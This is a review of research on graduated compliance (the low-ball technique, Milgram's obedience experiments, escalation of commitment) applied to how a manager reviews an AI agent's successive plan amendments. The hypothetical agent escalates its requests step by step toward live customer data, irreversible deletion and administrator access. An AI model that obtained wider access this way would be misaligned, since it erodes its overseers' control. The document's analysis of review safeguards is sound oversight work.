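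The same chapter attributes the low-ball effect to cognitive dissonance, saying that buyers set aside their doubts after agreeing and exaggerate the value of what they are about to get. Cialdini and colleagues had tested and rejected that explanation, along with self-perception. Burger and Caputo conclude that commitment to the task, commitment to the person and self-presentation probably all contribute, but that existing experiments do not show how much each one matters. Burger and Petty's results still make it seem unlikely that commitment to the task accounts for most of the effect.

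### How large and how reliable the effect is

Burger and Caputo combined 19 comparisons from English-language journals. Overall, 53.7% of people in the low-ball groups agreed to the costlier request, compared with 32.6% of controls. They give the effect as a correlation of .21 and an odds ratio of 2.41. (The group sizes in their table add up to slightly more than the totals they used, but correcting this moves both rates down by only about one point.)

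They pooled raw counts, as Burger had done in the foot-in-the-door review, but here the pooling did not create the effect. Calculating the difference within each study and then averaging the 19 differences gives about 22 percentage points, almost the same as the pooled 21. The largest difference comes from Robert Joule's experiment on getting smokers to go without tobacco, in which 75% of the low-ball group agreed, compared with 4% of the controls. Without that experiment, the average is still about 20 points.

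Publication bias remains a concern, because Burger and Caputo included only published studies and many of them were small. The two largest comparisons are reassuring, with differences of 17.5 points (160 people per group) and 23 points (about 135 per group). *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the low-ball compliance-gaining procedure* (2016) covered 23 studies and 4,733 people and found a somewhat smaller correlation of .16, with an odds ratio of 2.47. If about 40% of people agree overall, a correlation of .16 means about 16 extra agreements for every 100 people asked, which is near the top of the range in the meta-analyses of foot-in-the-door. These studies tested the general procedure with different requests and settings, so they cannot replace a large direct replication of the 1978 experiments or of Burger and Petty's change of requester.

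The size of the increase seems to matter a great deal. Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989) asked people for a total of $2 for the American Cancer Society. They asked the control group for the full amount at once. They asked the others for a smaller donation first and, after these people agreed, requested the rest.

| First amount | Final amount | Gave $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $2 | 40.5% |
| $1 | $2 | 18.9% |
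| $0.50 | $2 | 10.8% |
| $2 (controls) | $2 | 26.3% |

Only the smallest increase did better than asking for $2 outright, and even that 14-point advantage has an interval from about −7 to 35. Burger and Caputo found the same pattern in other studies. In the five comparisons where the request grew by at least half, 27.6% of the low-ball groups agreed, compared with 35.5% of the controls, though the difference could be due to chance. These five included all four comparisons that found no advantage for the low-ball procedure. A steep increase may look like a trick and provoke reactance, or people may judge the new price against the old one, so that $2 seems expensive after 50 cents. Burger and Caputo could not include most of the studies in this analysis because there is no obvious way to express a change such as a 7 a.m. start as a percentage increase.

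The 2016 meta-analysis found a stronger effect for requests that took a lot of effort. This is compatible with Burger and Caputo's result, since the added demand can be small even when the request is demanding. The meta-analysis also found a stronger effect when the final request came after a delay, as it often would for a plan that runs over several days.

### From favours to professional review

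In most of these experiments, people were deciding whether to do a small favour for a stranger. Refusing meant disappointing someone who had been polite to them, whereas refusing is part of a reviewer's job. The manager's approval covered the plan as the agent described it, so turning down a riskier version breaks no promise. If the low-ball effect comes mainly from a sense of obligation to the requester, it should be weaker in professional review, provided that reviewers see their role this way. But a reviewer who has worked with the same colleague for years may feel more obliged than a student does to a stranger.

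Other differences could make reviewers easier to sway. The students bore the inconvenience themselves, by getting up early or giving up an evening, while a manager who approves access to the live database puts the company's records at risk. The students also understood exactly what a 7 a.m. start involved, but the danger of granting an administrator's account is much less obvious. Reviewers' earlier approvals are also usually on record, which gives them more reason to worry about looking inconsistent.

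The low-ball experiments measured how often people agreed, not whether they were right to agree. A student who keeps a 7 a.m. appointment has not made an error. The results therefore show that earlier agreement can make people accept worse terms, but not that it makes them misjudge how bad those terms are. A reviewer might see the added risk clearly and still approve the change to avoid letting somebody down.

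The design of a review process should depend on whether reviewers feel committed to the task or to the person making the request. If the commitment is to the person, having someone else present the amendment should weaken it, as in Burger and Petty's experiment. A new presenter would make little difference if the commitment is to the task, so the company would need a new reviewer. Disclosing the likely drawbacks before the first approval should help in either case, because the reviewer then can't start by agreeing to a version without them.

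The standard procedure raises the cost only once, whereas the manager faced five amendments. Wang and colleagues did not test raising the price from 50 cents to $2 in several small steps. If people compare each new price with the last one they accepted, small steps might work even though the single jump failed.

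## Thirty small steps: graduated shocks in Milgram's obedience studies

Participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments faced 29 small steps in a row. Their behaviour is the best-known example of graduated compliance, in which someone obtains obedience or agreement through a series of small increases.

Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men for what he described as research on memory and punishment. Each man acted as a teacher and had to give a learner in another room an electric shock after every wrong answer. The generator had 30 switches, rising from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps, and the experimenter told the teacher to move up one switch with each mistake. The shocks were fake, and the learner was working for Milgram.

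Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts. The other 14 all gave at least 300 volts before refusing. Psychiatrists, students and middle-class adults had expected most people to refuse by 150 volts, according to Macmillan.

### Gilbert's argument about the steps

In 1981 the psychologist Stephen Gilbert argued that the gradual increase in shocks helped to produce the obedience. As Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) summarize his argument in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, the first shock is so weak that it does little more than signal the learner's mistake, so the teacher has no good reason to refuse to give it. By the time the learner is plainly suffering, the teacher has already obeyed many times.

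Equal steps also give the teacher no obvious place to stop. A teacher who has just given 180 volts and wants to refuse 195 has to explain why another 15 volts makes the difference, and any reason he gives will probably count against the 180 volts as well. Each step also added proportionally less to the shock before it. The second switch doubled the first shock, while the last switch added only about 3% to the previous one. A teacher who compared each shock only with the one before would have found the increases less and less noticeable as the voltage became more dangerous.

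Grzyb and Dolinski (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, call the graduated shocks a "multiple foot-in-the-door". They suggest that the same process helps explain how ordinary Germans came to take part in Nazi crimes, first painting a star on a Jewish shop window and then throwing a stone through it. The example illustrates the idea but is not evidence for it, because the people who threw stones may have been willing to do so from the start.

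Some foot-in-the-door results support Gilbert's argument. Each shock continued a task the teacher had already begun, and in the studies Burger reviewed, compliance rose most when the second request continued the first. But the same experimenter made every request without a pause, and in Chartrand and colleagues' experiment, an immediate second request from the same person backfired.

Milgram's data don't show how much the small steps contributed to obedience. He ran about two dozen variations, changing such things as the distance between teacher and learner, but he never varied the size of the steps or told people to begin high up the scale. In one variation, the teachers chose the level of each shock themselves, and only 2.5% went up to the maximum of 450 volts. Small steps alone were therefore not enough to take most people that far. However, this variation removed the order to increase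 the shock, so it doesn't show how much the steps contribute when someone gives that order.

*Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments*, published in The Conversation, describes an analysis of 21 of Milgram's conditions. The strongest predictor of full obedience was whether the experimenter directed the teacher to give constantly rising shocks. The direction and the rise came together, so this analysis also cannot separate their effects.

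### Starting with a strong shock

Gilbert asked what people would do if the experimenter told them to start with a severe shock, such as 150 volts. If people obey mainly because they have worked up to severe shocks gradually, many who start at 150 volts should refuse. Tomasz Grzyb and Dariusz Dolinski, psychologists at SWPS University in Wrocław, Poland, studied this question. Dolinski also ran the foot-in-the-door experiment with the non-existent street.

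Grzyb and Dolinski tested Gilbert's hypothesis in two studies in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (2020), and neither supported it. They had already written in their 2017 paper, citing their own earlier work, that nobody had demonstrated his interpretation empirically.

These results are evidence against the strongest version of Gilbert's argument, that people would refuse a painful shock unless they had worked up to it. They are much weaker evidence against a moderate effect of small steps, because of how the team designs its experiments. For ethical reasons, the experiments normally end at the tenth switch, 150 volts. The team pays participants in advance and tells them they can leave at any time and keep the money. In the 2017 procedure, the learner grunts after the first three shocks and cries out more and more loudly after the next seven.

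Almost everyone obeys in this shortened procedure, and the groups are usually small. The experiment in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* had 20 people in each of two groups, and 35 of the 40 pressed all ten switches. The 2025 experiment had 40 people per group. The table assumes that 90% of people who climb step by step obey. It shows how far obedience would have to fall among people who start at 150 volts for experiments of these sizes to detect the difference four times in five.

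| People in each group | Obedience after climbing | Obedience needed in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | About 52% |
| 40 | 90% | About 65% |
| 100 | 90% | About 75% |

So an experiment with 40 people per group would reliably detect only a fall of about 25 percentage points or more. If small steps added 15 points, near the top of the average range for foot-in-the-door effects, the experiment would find a significant difference only about four times in ten, or about one time in four with 20 people per group.

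The 2025 experiment tested a different idea, but it shows why a non-significant result in a test of small steps calls for caution. Some participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner his syllables before testing him, while others only tested him. Of those who only tested him, 90% pressed all ten switches, compared with 77.5% of those who had taught him. The difference was not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 28 percentage points. Grzyb and Dolinski still thought the teaching probably mattered, partly because the experimenter had to urge the teachers on more often.

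High obedience also creates a ceiling effect, which larger groups would not fix. If nine people in ten will give a 150-volt shock simply because a professor asks them to, small steps can persuade only the tenth. Gilbert's argument is most useful for explaining obedience at 300 or 450 volts, where far more people might refuse if asked without the earlier steps. An experiment that ends at 150 volts leaves out these levels and the rest of the 20 higher switches. In the 1963 experiment, all 40 men gave 150 volts, and their behaviour diverged only later.

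Starting at 150 volts changes other things besides the number of earlier shocks:

- People who climb have ten chances to refuse, while people who start at the tenth switch have one. In the standard condition of the 2017 experiment, three of the 20 participants refused, at the fourth, seventh and eighth switches. All 17 who reached the tenth pressed it.
- People who climb have heard the learner's cries grow louder. This could make them more reluctant to continue, and might cancel out any commitment they feel.
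- People who climb have also seen that the learner goes on answering after each shock, which may reassure them.

A cleaner experiment would have one participant give the first nine shocks while a second listened in the same room. The experimenter would then choose at random which of them had to give the tenth. Both would have heard the same cries and answers, but only one would have earlier shocks to justify. This matches the comparison between a committed manager and a fresh reviewer who has the full file.

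### Where people refused

If equal steps leave people without a reason to stop, a clear change partway through the series might supply one. In the 1963 experiment, such a change came at 300 volts, when the learner, who did not speak, pounded on the wall. Five men refused to go any higher, and four more refused after one further shock, so nine of the 14 refusals came within two switches of the pounding.

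Along with the pounding, the men faced a new switch label at that point. The switches were labeled in groups, and the next one, at 315 volts, was the first marked "Extreme Intensity Shock". Some of the men may have stopped because of the label.

In later versions, the learner shouted through the wall and first demanded to be let out at 150 volts. Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, combined eight of the experiments and found that people were most likely to refuse at this point in all of them. A change of label cannot explain this, because 150 volts falls in the middle of the group marked "Strong Shock". Refusals also did not track the learner's increasing expressions of pain. People seem to have responded more to a change in what the learner was asking for than to a gradual worsening of his condition.

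Packer also found that the experiments with less obedience overall had more refusals at 150 volts, and that no other voltage showed this relationship. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, since everyone who refuses at 150 volts lowers the overall rate of obedience. A more important limitation is that Milgram did not randomly assign participants to hear the demand or not. The learner's script tied the demand to a particular voltage, so Packer compared different points in a series rather than otherwise identical groups.

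In 2009, Jerry Burger, who also reviewed the foot-in-the-door and low-ball experiments, ran a partial replication that stopped at the 150-volt point, once people had heard the learner's demand and shown whether they would continue. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* explains that he chose this point because most of Milgram's participants who passed it went on to the end. Burger also screened out people who might find the experience too distressing and told participants several times that they could leave and keep their payment.

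In Burger's experiment, 70% were ready to continue after the demand, compared with 82.5% in the version of Milgram's experiment he repeated. With 40 people in each, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 31 points, so the results are compatible with no change or a considerable fall. Burger also had some participants watch another person refuse, and they were about as likely to continue as those who had not seen a refusal. This suggests that seeing someone refuse did not make stopping much easier.

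In the version that Burger repeated, 33 of Milgram's 40 participants continued past 150 volts and 26 reached 450. Half of the 14 people who refused had therefore done so by the learner's first demand, at 150 volts, and the rest refused during the remaining 20 switches. Either commitment or selection could explain this pattern. Continuing past the demand may have committed people to the rest of the series, since objecting later would have meant admitting that they should have listened the first time. But the people most willing to refuse had already left, so those who remained were more obedient on average, whether or not they felt committed.

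The Psychologist, a British Psychological Society magazine, describes a later analysis by Burger's team of what participants said during the experiment. Participants' remarks about their own responsibility were related to whether they stopped at 150 volts, but their expressions of concern for the learner were not. People who expressed more concern needed more urging from the experimenter but were just as likely to continue. If participants asked, the experimenter told them that he was responsible for any harm. The analysis is correlational, and people who had already decided to stop may have been more inclined to talk about responsibility.

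The third of the manager's five amendments moves the work from a copy to the live database, and the fifth removes the only way back. Both are changes in kind, but nothing marks them as clearly as the learner's demand to be released did in Milgram's study. A company could create explicit break points by writing in the original plan that any change to live data or any deletion requires a new decision about the whole plan. Packer's results make this reasonable to try. They don't show that it would work, because a written rule is less forceful than a person withdrawing consent, and most people continued even when the learner demanded to be released.

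### How well the obedience results have held up

Researchers have not repeated the full procedure up to 450 volts in recent decades, because it distressed participants so much. In *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, Blass (1999) reviewed earlier studies that did and found no sign that obedience had declined over time. More recent replications are partial, and their results are easy to misread because they measure different things.

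Dolinski, Grzyb and colleagues (2017) ran the ten-switch version in Poland with 80 men and women. *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* reports that 90% pressed every switch, up to 150 volts. All 40 of Milgram's 1963 participants were still obeying at that voltage. Newshub (2017) presented the Polish rate as higher than Milgram's by comparing it with the 65% who obeyed up to 450 volts, and suggested that the absence of screaming might explain the difference.

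| Experiment | What participants did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Milgram, 1963 | Gave 150 volts | 100% |
| Milgram, 1963 | Gave 450 volts | 65% |
| Milgram, with a spoken demand at 150 volts | Continued after the demand | 82.5% |
| Burger, 2009 | Were ready to continue after the demand | 70% |
| Dolinski and colleagues, 2017 | Gave 150 volts | 90% |

The Polish figure is also not directly comparable with Burger's, because pressing the tenth switch is easier than agreeing to press the eleventh after the learner has asked to be released. Alan Elms, who assisted Milgram in 1961, made a similar point about Burger's study in Medical Xpress' *Replicating Milgram* (2008). He thought the shorter procedure was useful for testing what changes obedience, but that researchers could not compare the absolute level of obedience it produced with the level at 450 volts.

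Grzyb, Dolinski and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, recruited people online and replaced Milgram's large generator with a smaller device connected to a computer. Obedience was again close to what Milgram had observed. Holding the experiment at a university, or presenting it as science rather than marketing research, made no significant difference. FORRT's *Replicating Milgram*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this as a successful replication of Burger's study.

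Most of the recent evidence therefore supports the same conclusion, but much of it comes from one group of researchers. Grzyb says in Holistic News' *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority* that about 700 people took part in the Polish team's project over nearly a decade. Even with that many participants, any peculiarity shared by the team's experiments could affect all of their results.

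*Shock Treatment* (2015), one study that went beyond 150 volts, used actors. It reports that all 14 went to at least 195 volts and that they stopped at 301 volts on average. They also tended to go further in the variations where Milgram's participants had gone further. However, the actors were playing characters, and 14 people are too few to estimate an obedience rate with any precision.

### Other explanations for the obedience

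Milgram came to believe that his participants had entered an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018) describes this explanation as increasingly unconvincing. When people hesitated, the experimenter used four set phrases, ranging from a mild request to continue to a statement that they had no other choice. Critics point out that the requests generally worked and the last phrase, an outright order, always failed, which is odd if people were following orders. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from a professor can feel like an order. They add that the last phrase contradicted the earlier promise that people were free to leave.

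The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam proposed instead that participants identified with the experimenter and his scientific goals. In this account, which they call engaged followership, people give the shocks because they think the research is worthwhile. They asked people to read descriptions of Milgram's variations and judge whom the teacher would identify with. Obedience was higher in the variations where these readers expected the teacher to identify more with the experimenter.

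Grzyb and Dolinski object that in Milgram's most widely cited version, experts thought the teacher would identify more with the learner, yet obedience was among the highest. They also cite the marketing result, since people should care less about a commercial test than about science. This evidence is only moderately strong, because participants might have wanted to help a marketing researcher too. And if nearly everyone obeys in both conditions, the experiment has the same ceiling problem as the tests of small steps.

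Recordings of the original sessions raise a different difficulty. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports an analysis in which the seemingly obedient participants broke the rules of the memory study most of the time. People who believed in the research would presumably have tried to follow the rules, so these participants may instead have been trying to get through an unpleasant hour.

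Fear of confrontation could also have kept people pressing the switches. Milgram noticed that participants dreaded seeming arrogant or rude if they refused the experimenter to his face. In the variations where stopping meant confronting the experimenter, full obedience averaged about 55%, compared with 11% where it did not. Those variations differed in other ways, but a randomised experiment had a similar result. Dolinski and Grzyb (2024), in *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*, placed 40 people in each of four conditions, with the experimenter and the learner each either in the same room as the participant or elsewhere. Participants obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room and less when the learner was.

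This explanation is compatible with Gilbert's. Someone who is afraid of seeming rude needs a good reason to refuse, and a series of equal steps makes one harder to find. In an essay in The Psychologist, Burger lists small increments as one of four features that made refusal difficult. But confrontation should matter much less to the manager with the customer records, because the agent is asking the manager for permission, whereas Milgram's experimenter was a scientist giving instructions to a volunteer. Milgram's 65% is therefore a poor guide to how often managers would approve a dangerous amendment.

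Many participants may also have never believed that the shocks were real. The analysis in The Conversation acknowledges evidence that Milgram's participants were sceptical and that his procedures were not standardised. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) adds that Milgram adjusted the procedure beforehand to produce high compliance. If so, the 65% obedience rate reflects a situation he had designed to produce obedience, not how people usually respond to authority.

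The Polish experiments give some reassurance that participants believed the shocks were real. In the 2017 replication, all but one of the 80 volunteers said they had thought the shocks were painful, even though people who have just hurt a stranger have an obvious motive to claim that they saw through the deception. However, they gave these answers afterwards, in an interview with the researchers. Any doubts would also affect the test of Gilbert's hypothesis, because someone who thinks the shocks are fake has little reason to care whether the first one is 15 volts or 150.

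## Funding a failing choice again: escalation of commitment

Milgram's participants had an experimenter telling them to go on, but people may also persist without such pressure, even after bad results. Escalation of commitment means putting further resources into a chosen course after it has gone badly. The manager with the customer records would face this problem if the agent's corrections to the live database overwrote some correct addresses and the agent then asked for an administrator's account to repair them. A new reviewer might want to stop the work, but the manager has a motive to hope that one more permission will fix the damage, having let the agent into the live database in the first place.

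### Staw's two divisions

In his 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. The company had $10 million of extra research money for either its consumer products or its industrial products division. Some students chose the division themselves, while others learned that another financial officer had already chosen.

All the students then saw results for the next five years. In one version, the chosen division had returned to profit while the other division had kept declining. In the other, the chosen division had got worse while the other division had recovered. The students divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked, and Staw measured how much went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

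| Results of the first investment | Student had chosen the division | Another officer had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | $13.07 million | $9.43 million |
| Good | $9.18 million | $8.35 million |

After bad results, people who had made the original choice themselves gave it an average of $3.64 million more than people who had not. After good results, the difference was $0.83 million. If the four groups were equal in size, Staw's test statistics imply a standard deviation of about $4.6 million, which makes the effect of having made the choice about d = 0.8 after bad results and 0.2 after good ones. The 95% confidence intervals for the differences in funding are about $2.0 million to $5.3 million after bad results and −$0.8 million to $2.5 million after good ones.

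Staw read this pattern as self-justification. The students gave the most money to divisions that they had chosen and that had then failed. They had a mistake to explain, and a late recovery would have shown that it was not a mistake after all. If they had simply trusted their own judgement, they should have favoured their own choice whatever the results, and if they had simply followed the results, they should have given more to a division that was doing well.

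The students who inherited the decision gave the division chosen earlier less than half of the money, whether it had done well or badly. They may have felt it was the other division's turn. The students who chose for themselves therefore need to be compared with this group rather than with an even split.

### Which parts of the pattern survived

Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers reported a failed replication in Economics and Business Review (2021). They translated Staw's materials into Polish and recruited 425 people, about half through social media and word of mouth and the rest through a paid online panel. They removed anyone who took less than 200 seconds or more than 3,000, which left 365. These participants gave more money to whichever division looked more promising, and there was no evidence that responsibility made them favour a failing one. Neither people's skill with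 numbers nor their tendency to think twice about an intuitive answer predicted escalation.

Staw had asked the students who chose a division to write a short justification of their choice. Białek and colleagues left this out of the Polish version because it could affect memory as well as commitment. The omission might matter. In the low-ball experiments by Burger and Cornelius, people became easier to sway once they had said yes aloud, so writing a justification might also strengthen commitment. With about 90 people in each group, the Polish study would almost always have detected an effect as large as Staw's, but it would have detected an effect of d = 0.3 after bad results only about half the time.

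Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, stayed closer to Staw's original study. They preregistered the replication, used his procedure and materials in English, and analysed the answers of 400 Americans recruited online in 2018. The sums are again out of $20 million.

| Results of the first investment | Participant had chosen the division | Another officer had chosen it |
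|---|---|---|
| Bad | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |
| Good | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |

The effect of responsibility replicated. Across good and bad results, people gave an average of about $1.9 million more to a division they had chosen themselves (d = 0.41, interval 0.21 to 0.60), compared with a difference of about $2.2 million in Staw's study.

The rest of Staw's pattern did not replicate. His students gave more after bad results, whereas the later participants gave more after good ones. The effect of responsibility was also no larger after failure. It was $1.42 million after bad results (interval about $0.1 million to $2.8 million) and $2.47 million after good ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants who had chosen a failing division gave it 42% of the new money, compared with 65% in Staw's experiment. They still gave it more than people who had inherited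 it did, but on average they moved money away from it.

The reversed effect of results is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the two experiments differ by about $5 million on this point. Perhaps Staw's students saw research money as a way to rescue a struggling division, while the later participants saw decline as a sign of a bad investment. It fits this explanation that even the students who inherited the choice gave slightly more after bad results, though that difference could be due to chance. The later participants were also older, averaging 39, and took part online. Dhanda and colleagues doubt that these differences explain much, because other findings from student samples have held up with online participants.

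The higher commitment after good results has been interpreted as support for self-justification. This is hard to accept, because a successful choice needs no defence. In 1976, the extra money people gave to a failed choice distinguished self-justification from simpler explanations, but that result did not replicate.

The same paper includes a second test of responsibility, based on a 2007 study by Wong and Kwong. Participants imagined waiting for a bus with a $10 bet against a friend that it would come soon. Some were told they had made the bet themselves, and others that they had taken it over from a friend. Responsibility had a large effect on willingness to continue the bet in the original study (d = 0.81), but an effect below 0.1 in the replication with 568 people. Those who had made the bet expected more regret if they withdrew and the bus then came, which favors continuing, but they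 also expected more regret if they continued and it did not come, which favors withdrawing.

FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a catalogue entry for Staw's experiment, lists the Polish study as a failed replication and a 2022 study of transferred responsibility as a mixed one. It does not include the 2025 replication. Looser tests have also had mixed results. Białek and colleagues cite research that found escalation in simulated management decisions but not in a marketing task, and among German participants but not Chinese ones.

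The wider literature looks more supportive of the escalation effect. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies, according to *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* (Jackson, Howes and colleagues, 2018). The meta-analysis linked escalation to responsibility for the first decision, money and time already spent, confidence, expertise and anticipated regret. A threat to the decision-maker's self-image or reputation was one of the strongest predictors. But a meta-analysis is affected by publication bias in the studies it combines, and the bus-stop replication found no effect of anticipated regret either. A preregistered study of 400 people is probably a better guide to the size of the effect than an average of older, smaller studies.

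### Liking the option from the start

People who choose a division to fund usually prefer it, but only some of those who inherit the choice do. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey argued in *Preference-based escalation* (2009) that this difference produces the effect of responsibility on escalation.

Suppose half of people prefer one division and half prefer the other, and everyone gives $12 million to their favourite and $8 million to the other. People who made the earlier choice themselves picked their favourite, so they give it $12 million. Only half of those who inherited a choice got their favourite, so they give the inherited division $10 million on average. This $2 million difference looks like an effect of responsibility, although nobody has changed their mind or justified anything. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it makes the two groups alike but doesn't make them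 equally likely to have the division they prefer.

In its simplest form, this explanation predicts the same gap after good results and bad ones, so it fits the 2025 replication better than it fits Staw's original results. It also fits the bus-stop replication, where every participant was asked to imagine believing that the bus would come soon. With that belief the same in all groups, responsibility made no detectable difference.

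Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured people's preferences and found that these accounted for the whole effect of responsibility, both in a hypothetical investment task and in a task where people could keep or drop a strategy. Sleesman and colleagues doubted this because preference had only a small effect in their meta-analysis, too small to explain the effect of responsibility. They also compared studies in which people really made the first decision with studies that merely told them they had. Only the people who really chose should mostly prefer the chosen option, yet escalation was about the same in both kinds of study. That result is also hard to explain by self-justification, since people should feel a greater need to defend a decision they really made.

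An experiment in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) separates the two explanations more directly. In it, 49 people in Germany played 150 rounds of simplified poker against a computer for real money. Before playing, they looked at every hand and said whether they would bet on it. In a third of the rounds, they made the first bet themselves. In the others, one of two computer advisers decided whether to make it. "Random" bet half the time regardless of the cards, and "Maximize" bet only when the player was more likely to win or tie than to lose. The player always made the second decision, whether to risk 100 more points or keep them.

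Winning earned 300 points, so continuing was worthwhile only when the chance of losing was below two thirds. The table shows the fitted statistical model's estimates for hands that players had said in advance they would bet on.

| Who made the first bet | Continued at a 30% chance of losing | Continued at an 80% chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| The player | 94% | 65% |
| "Random" | 82% | 44% |

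Players were more likely to continue with hands they had liked in advance, as the preference explanation predicts. But with preference held constant, they were still more likely to continue after making the first bet themselves. This tendency helped them when the odds were good, because the usual error then was quitting too early, but it hurt them when the odds were bad.

Preference may still explain part of the remaining effect. Players only answered yes or no about each hand, so a hand they were keen on counted the same as one they would barely have played. They probably preferred the hands they later bet real points on. Even so, this experiment is better evidence than Staw's design that choosing an option has some effect beyond that of liking it.

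There is less evidence with real stakes than the number of studies suggests. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* describes a 1998 experiment in which Kirby and Davis had people solve anagrams with a particular strategy. Those who had chosen the strategy invested more in continuing with it after it seemed to fail. But the bad feedback was invented, and the profits only bought raffle tickets, of which everyone ended up with the same number. Negrini and colleagues (2020) used real incentives and found no effect of responsibility. However, their participants knew neither the cost of the first investment nor its chance of success when they made it, so they may not have felt to blame for the outcome.

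When a company brings in a colleague to review a plan's fifth amendment, the colleague may refuse it because they never liked the plan, while a manager who always liked the plan may approve it. Changing the reviewer would then change the decision even though the earlier approvals had no effect on anyone's judgement. To isolate the commitment effect, the company would have to ask both people what they thought of the original plan before any amendments arrived.

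### Losses, hope and the need to be right

Another explanation, from prospect theory, is that people who are already losing will gamble to avoid a sure loss. Morgan and Hansen (2006), in *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions*, argued that earlier comparisons had described the options in different terms to different groups. When they removed those differences, prospect theory predicted escalation better than self-justification did. The preregistered third experiment in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* varied how the outcomes were described. Its 80 participants were more likely to continue when the outcomes were described as losses than as gains.

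Prospect theory alone does not explain why responsibility matters. An executive who inherits a failing division has the same loss in the accounts as the one who chose it. The theory must also assume that people feel a loss more when they caused it. Two studies suggest that losses and responsibility interact. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, retested Staw's question with the methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the first investment. In a 1995 experiment by Rutledge with groups of three, responsibility had a larger effect when the consequences were described as losses than as savings.

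Staw's task also differs from the gamble in prospect theory because the students could not stop investing. They had to give the whole $20 million to the two divisions. Prospect theory predicts more money for the failing division only if the students saw it as the risky bet that might win back the losses.

People may also continue because they reasonably expect things to improve. That hope was not absurd in Staw's case, since the past results did not show what another million would achieve, and research might do more for a struggling division than for one that had already recovered. But someone who inherits the division can have the same hope, so it can explain the effect of responsibility only if those who made the original choice are more optimistic or know something the others do not.

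The poker experiment tested whether better information could explain why players persisted more with their own bets. Players knew that "Maximize" bet only when the odds were good, so its first bet was more reliable evidence about a hand than their own. Again among hands they had liked in advance, players facing an 80% chance of losing continued, according to the model, with 65% of the hands they had bet on themselves and 49% of those "Maximize" had bet on. Players who were following the better evidence would not have favoured their own bets, though they may have overrated their own judgement without feeling any need to defend it.

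Other results weaken the case for self-justification. A person who needs to defend a failed decision might look for information that supports it, and a widely cited 1987 study by Conlon and Parks reported such a bias. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2012) tested for it in three experiments, including a direct replication with a much larger sample. People responsible for a failure did not search for information differently from people who had inherited it. However, someone can read balanced information and still give more weight to the favourable parts.

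*Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested whether escalation requires responsibility and bad results, the conditions for self-justification. In a sample of 257 undergraduates, both contributed to escalation, but it also occurred without them. Escalation must therefore have other causes, though self-justification could still contribute.

The theory behind self-justification has also lost support, because free choice made no detectable difference to opinions in the large dissonance experiment by Vaidis and colleagues. Staw's manipulation of responsibility resembles free choice, since only the students who chose a division had to reconcile a bad decision of their own with seeing themselves as competent. But the students in the later experiment had not made a $10 million investment that failed, and the experiment measured attitudes rather than spending. The result is a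 reason to doubt the general mechanism, but it does not test self-justification after a costly failure.

Preference is the best supported of these explanations for why people who made a choice differ from people who inherited it, and the poker results suggest that making the choice has an additional effect. There is much less evidence that people become especially attached to a choice because it failed. In the 2025 replication, people favoured their own choice at least as much after good results as after bad ones. The manager's amendments may arrive while everything seems to be going well, but that would not make the manager as impartial as a fresh reviewer.

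### Several decisions in a row

Staw's students made only one further decision after seeing the results. The effect might grow, level off or reverse as a reviewer decides on a series of amendments.

Early studies found different patterns of investment after repeated failure. Staw and Frederick Fox reported in 1977 that people invested heavily in a failing venture at first, cut back after more bad news, and then invested significantly more at the third decision. In a 1986 experiment by Bruce McCain, people who made up to ten decisions increased their commitment immediately after the first failure and reduced it from then on. McCain's longer series is more informative about where people end up, because Staw and Fox's study stopped at the third decision and cannot show whether the renewed increase would have lasted.

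Jackson and colleagues asked 110 students to act as a vice president in charge of developing a radar-scrambling aeroplane. After an initial investment, the students received up to four further requests for money, each with the news that the project was still unfinished. Each time, they could abandon the project or invest a sum within a fixed range.

| Decision | Permitted range | Estimated average investment | Position within the range |
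|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5–10 million | $6.3 million | 26% |
| 2 | $3–6 million | $3.45 million | 15% |
| 3 | $2–5 million | $2.24 million | 8% |
| 4 | $4–7 million | $4.12 million | 4% |
| 5 | $1–4 million | $1.06 million | 2% |

In the last column, 0% is the smallest permitted sum and 100% the largest. By the end, those who continued gave close to the minimum. Even so, someone who invested the average amount each time would have spent about $10.9 million on top of the initial $6.3 million. Similarly, a reviewer who reluctantly approves a series of amendments, each in the narrowest form offered, can end up far from the original plan.

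About 98% of students continued at the first further request, but only 68% did at the last. Jackson and colleagues take this to mean that 68% never abandoned the project, but the figure seems to cover only the students still taking part at the last request. If the rate fell slowly at first and faster later, as in their statistical model, only about 54% would have continued through all four requests. This lower figure is compatible with their conclusion, which refers to "over half of the participants".

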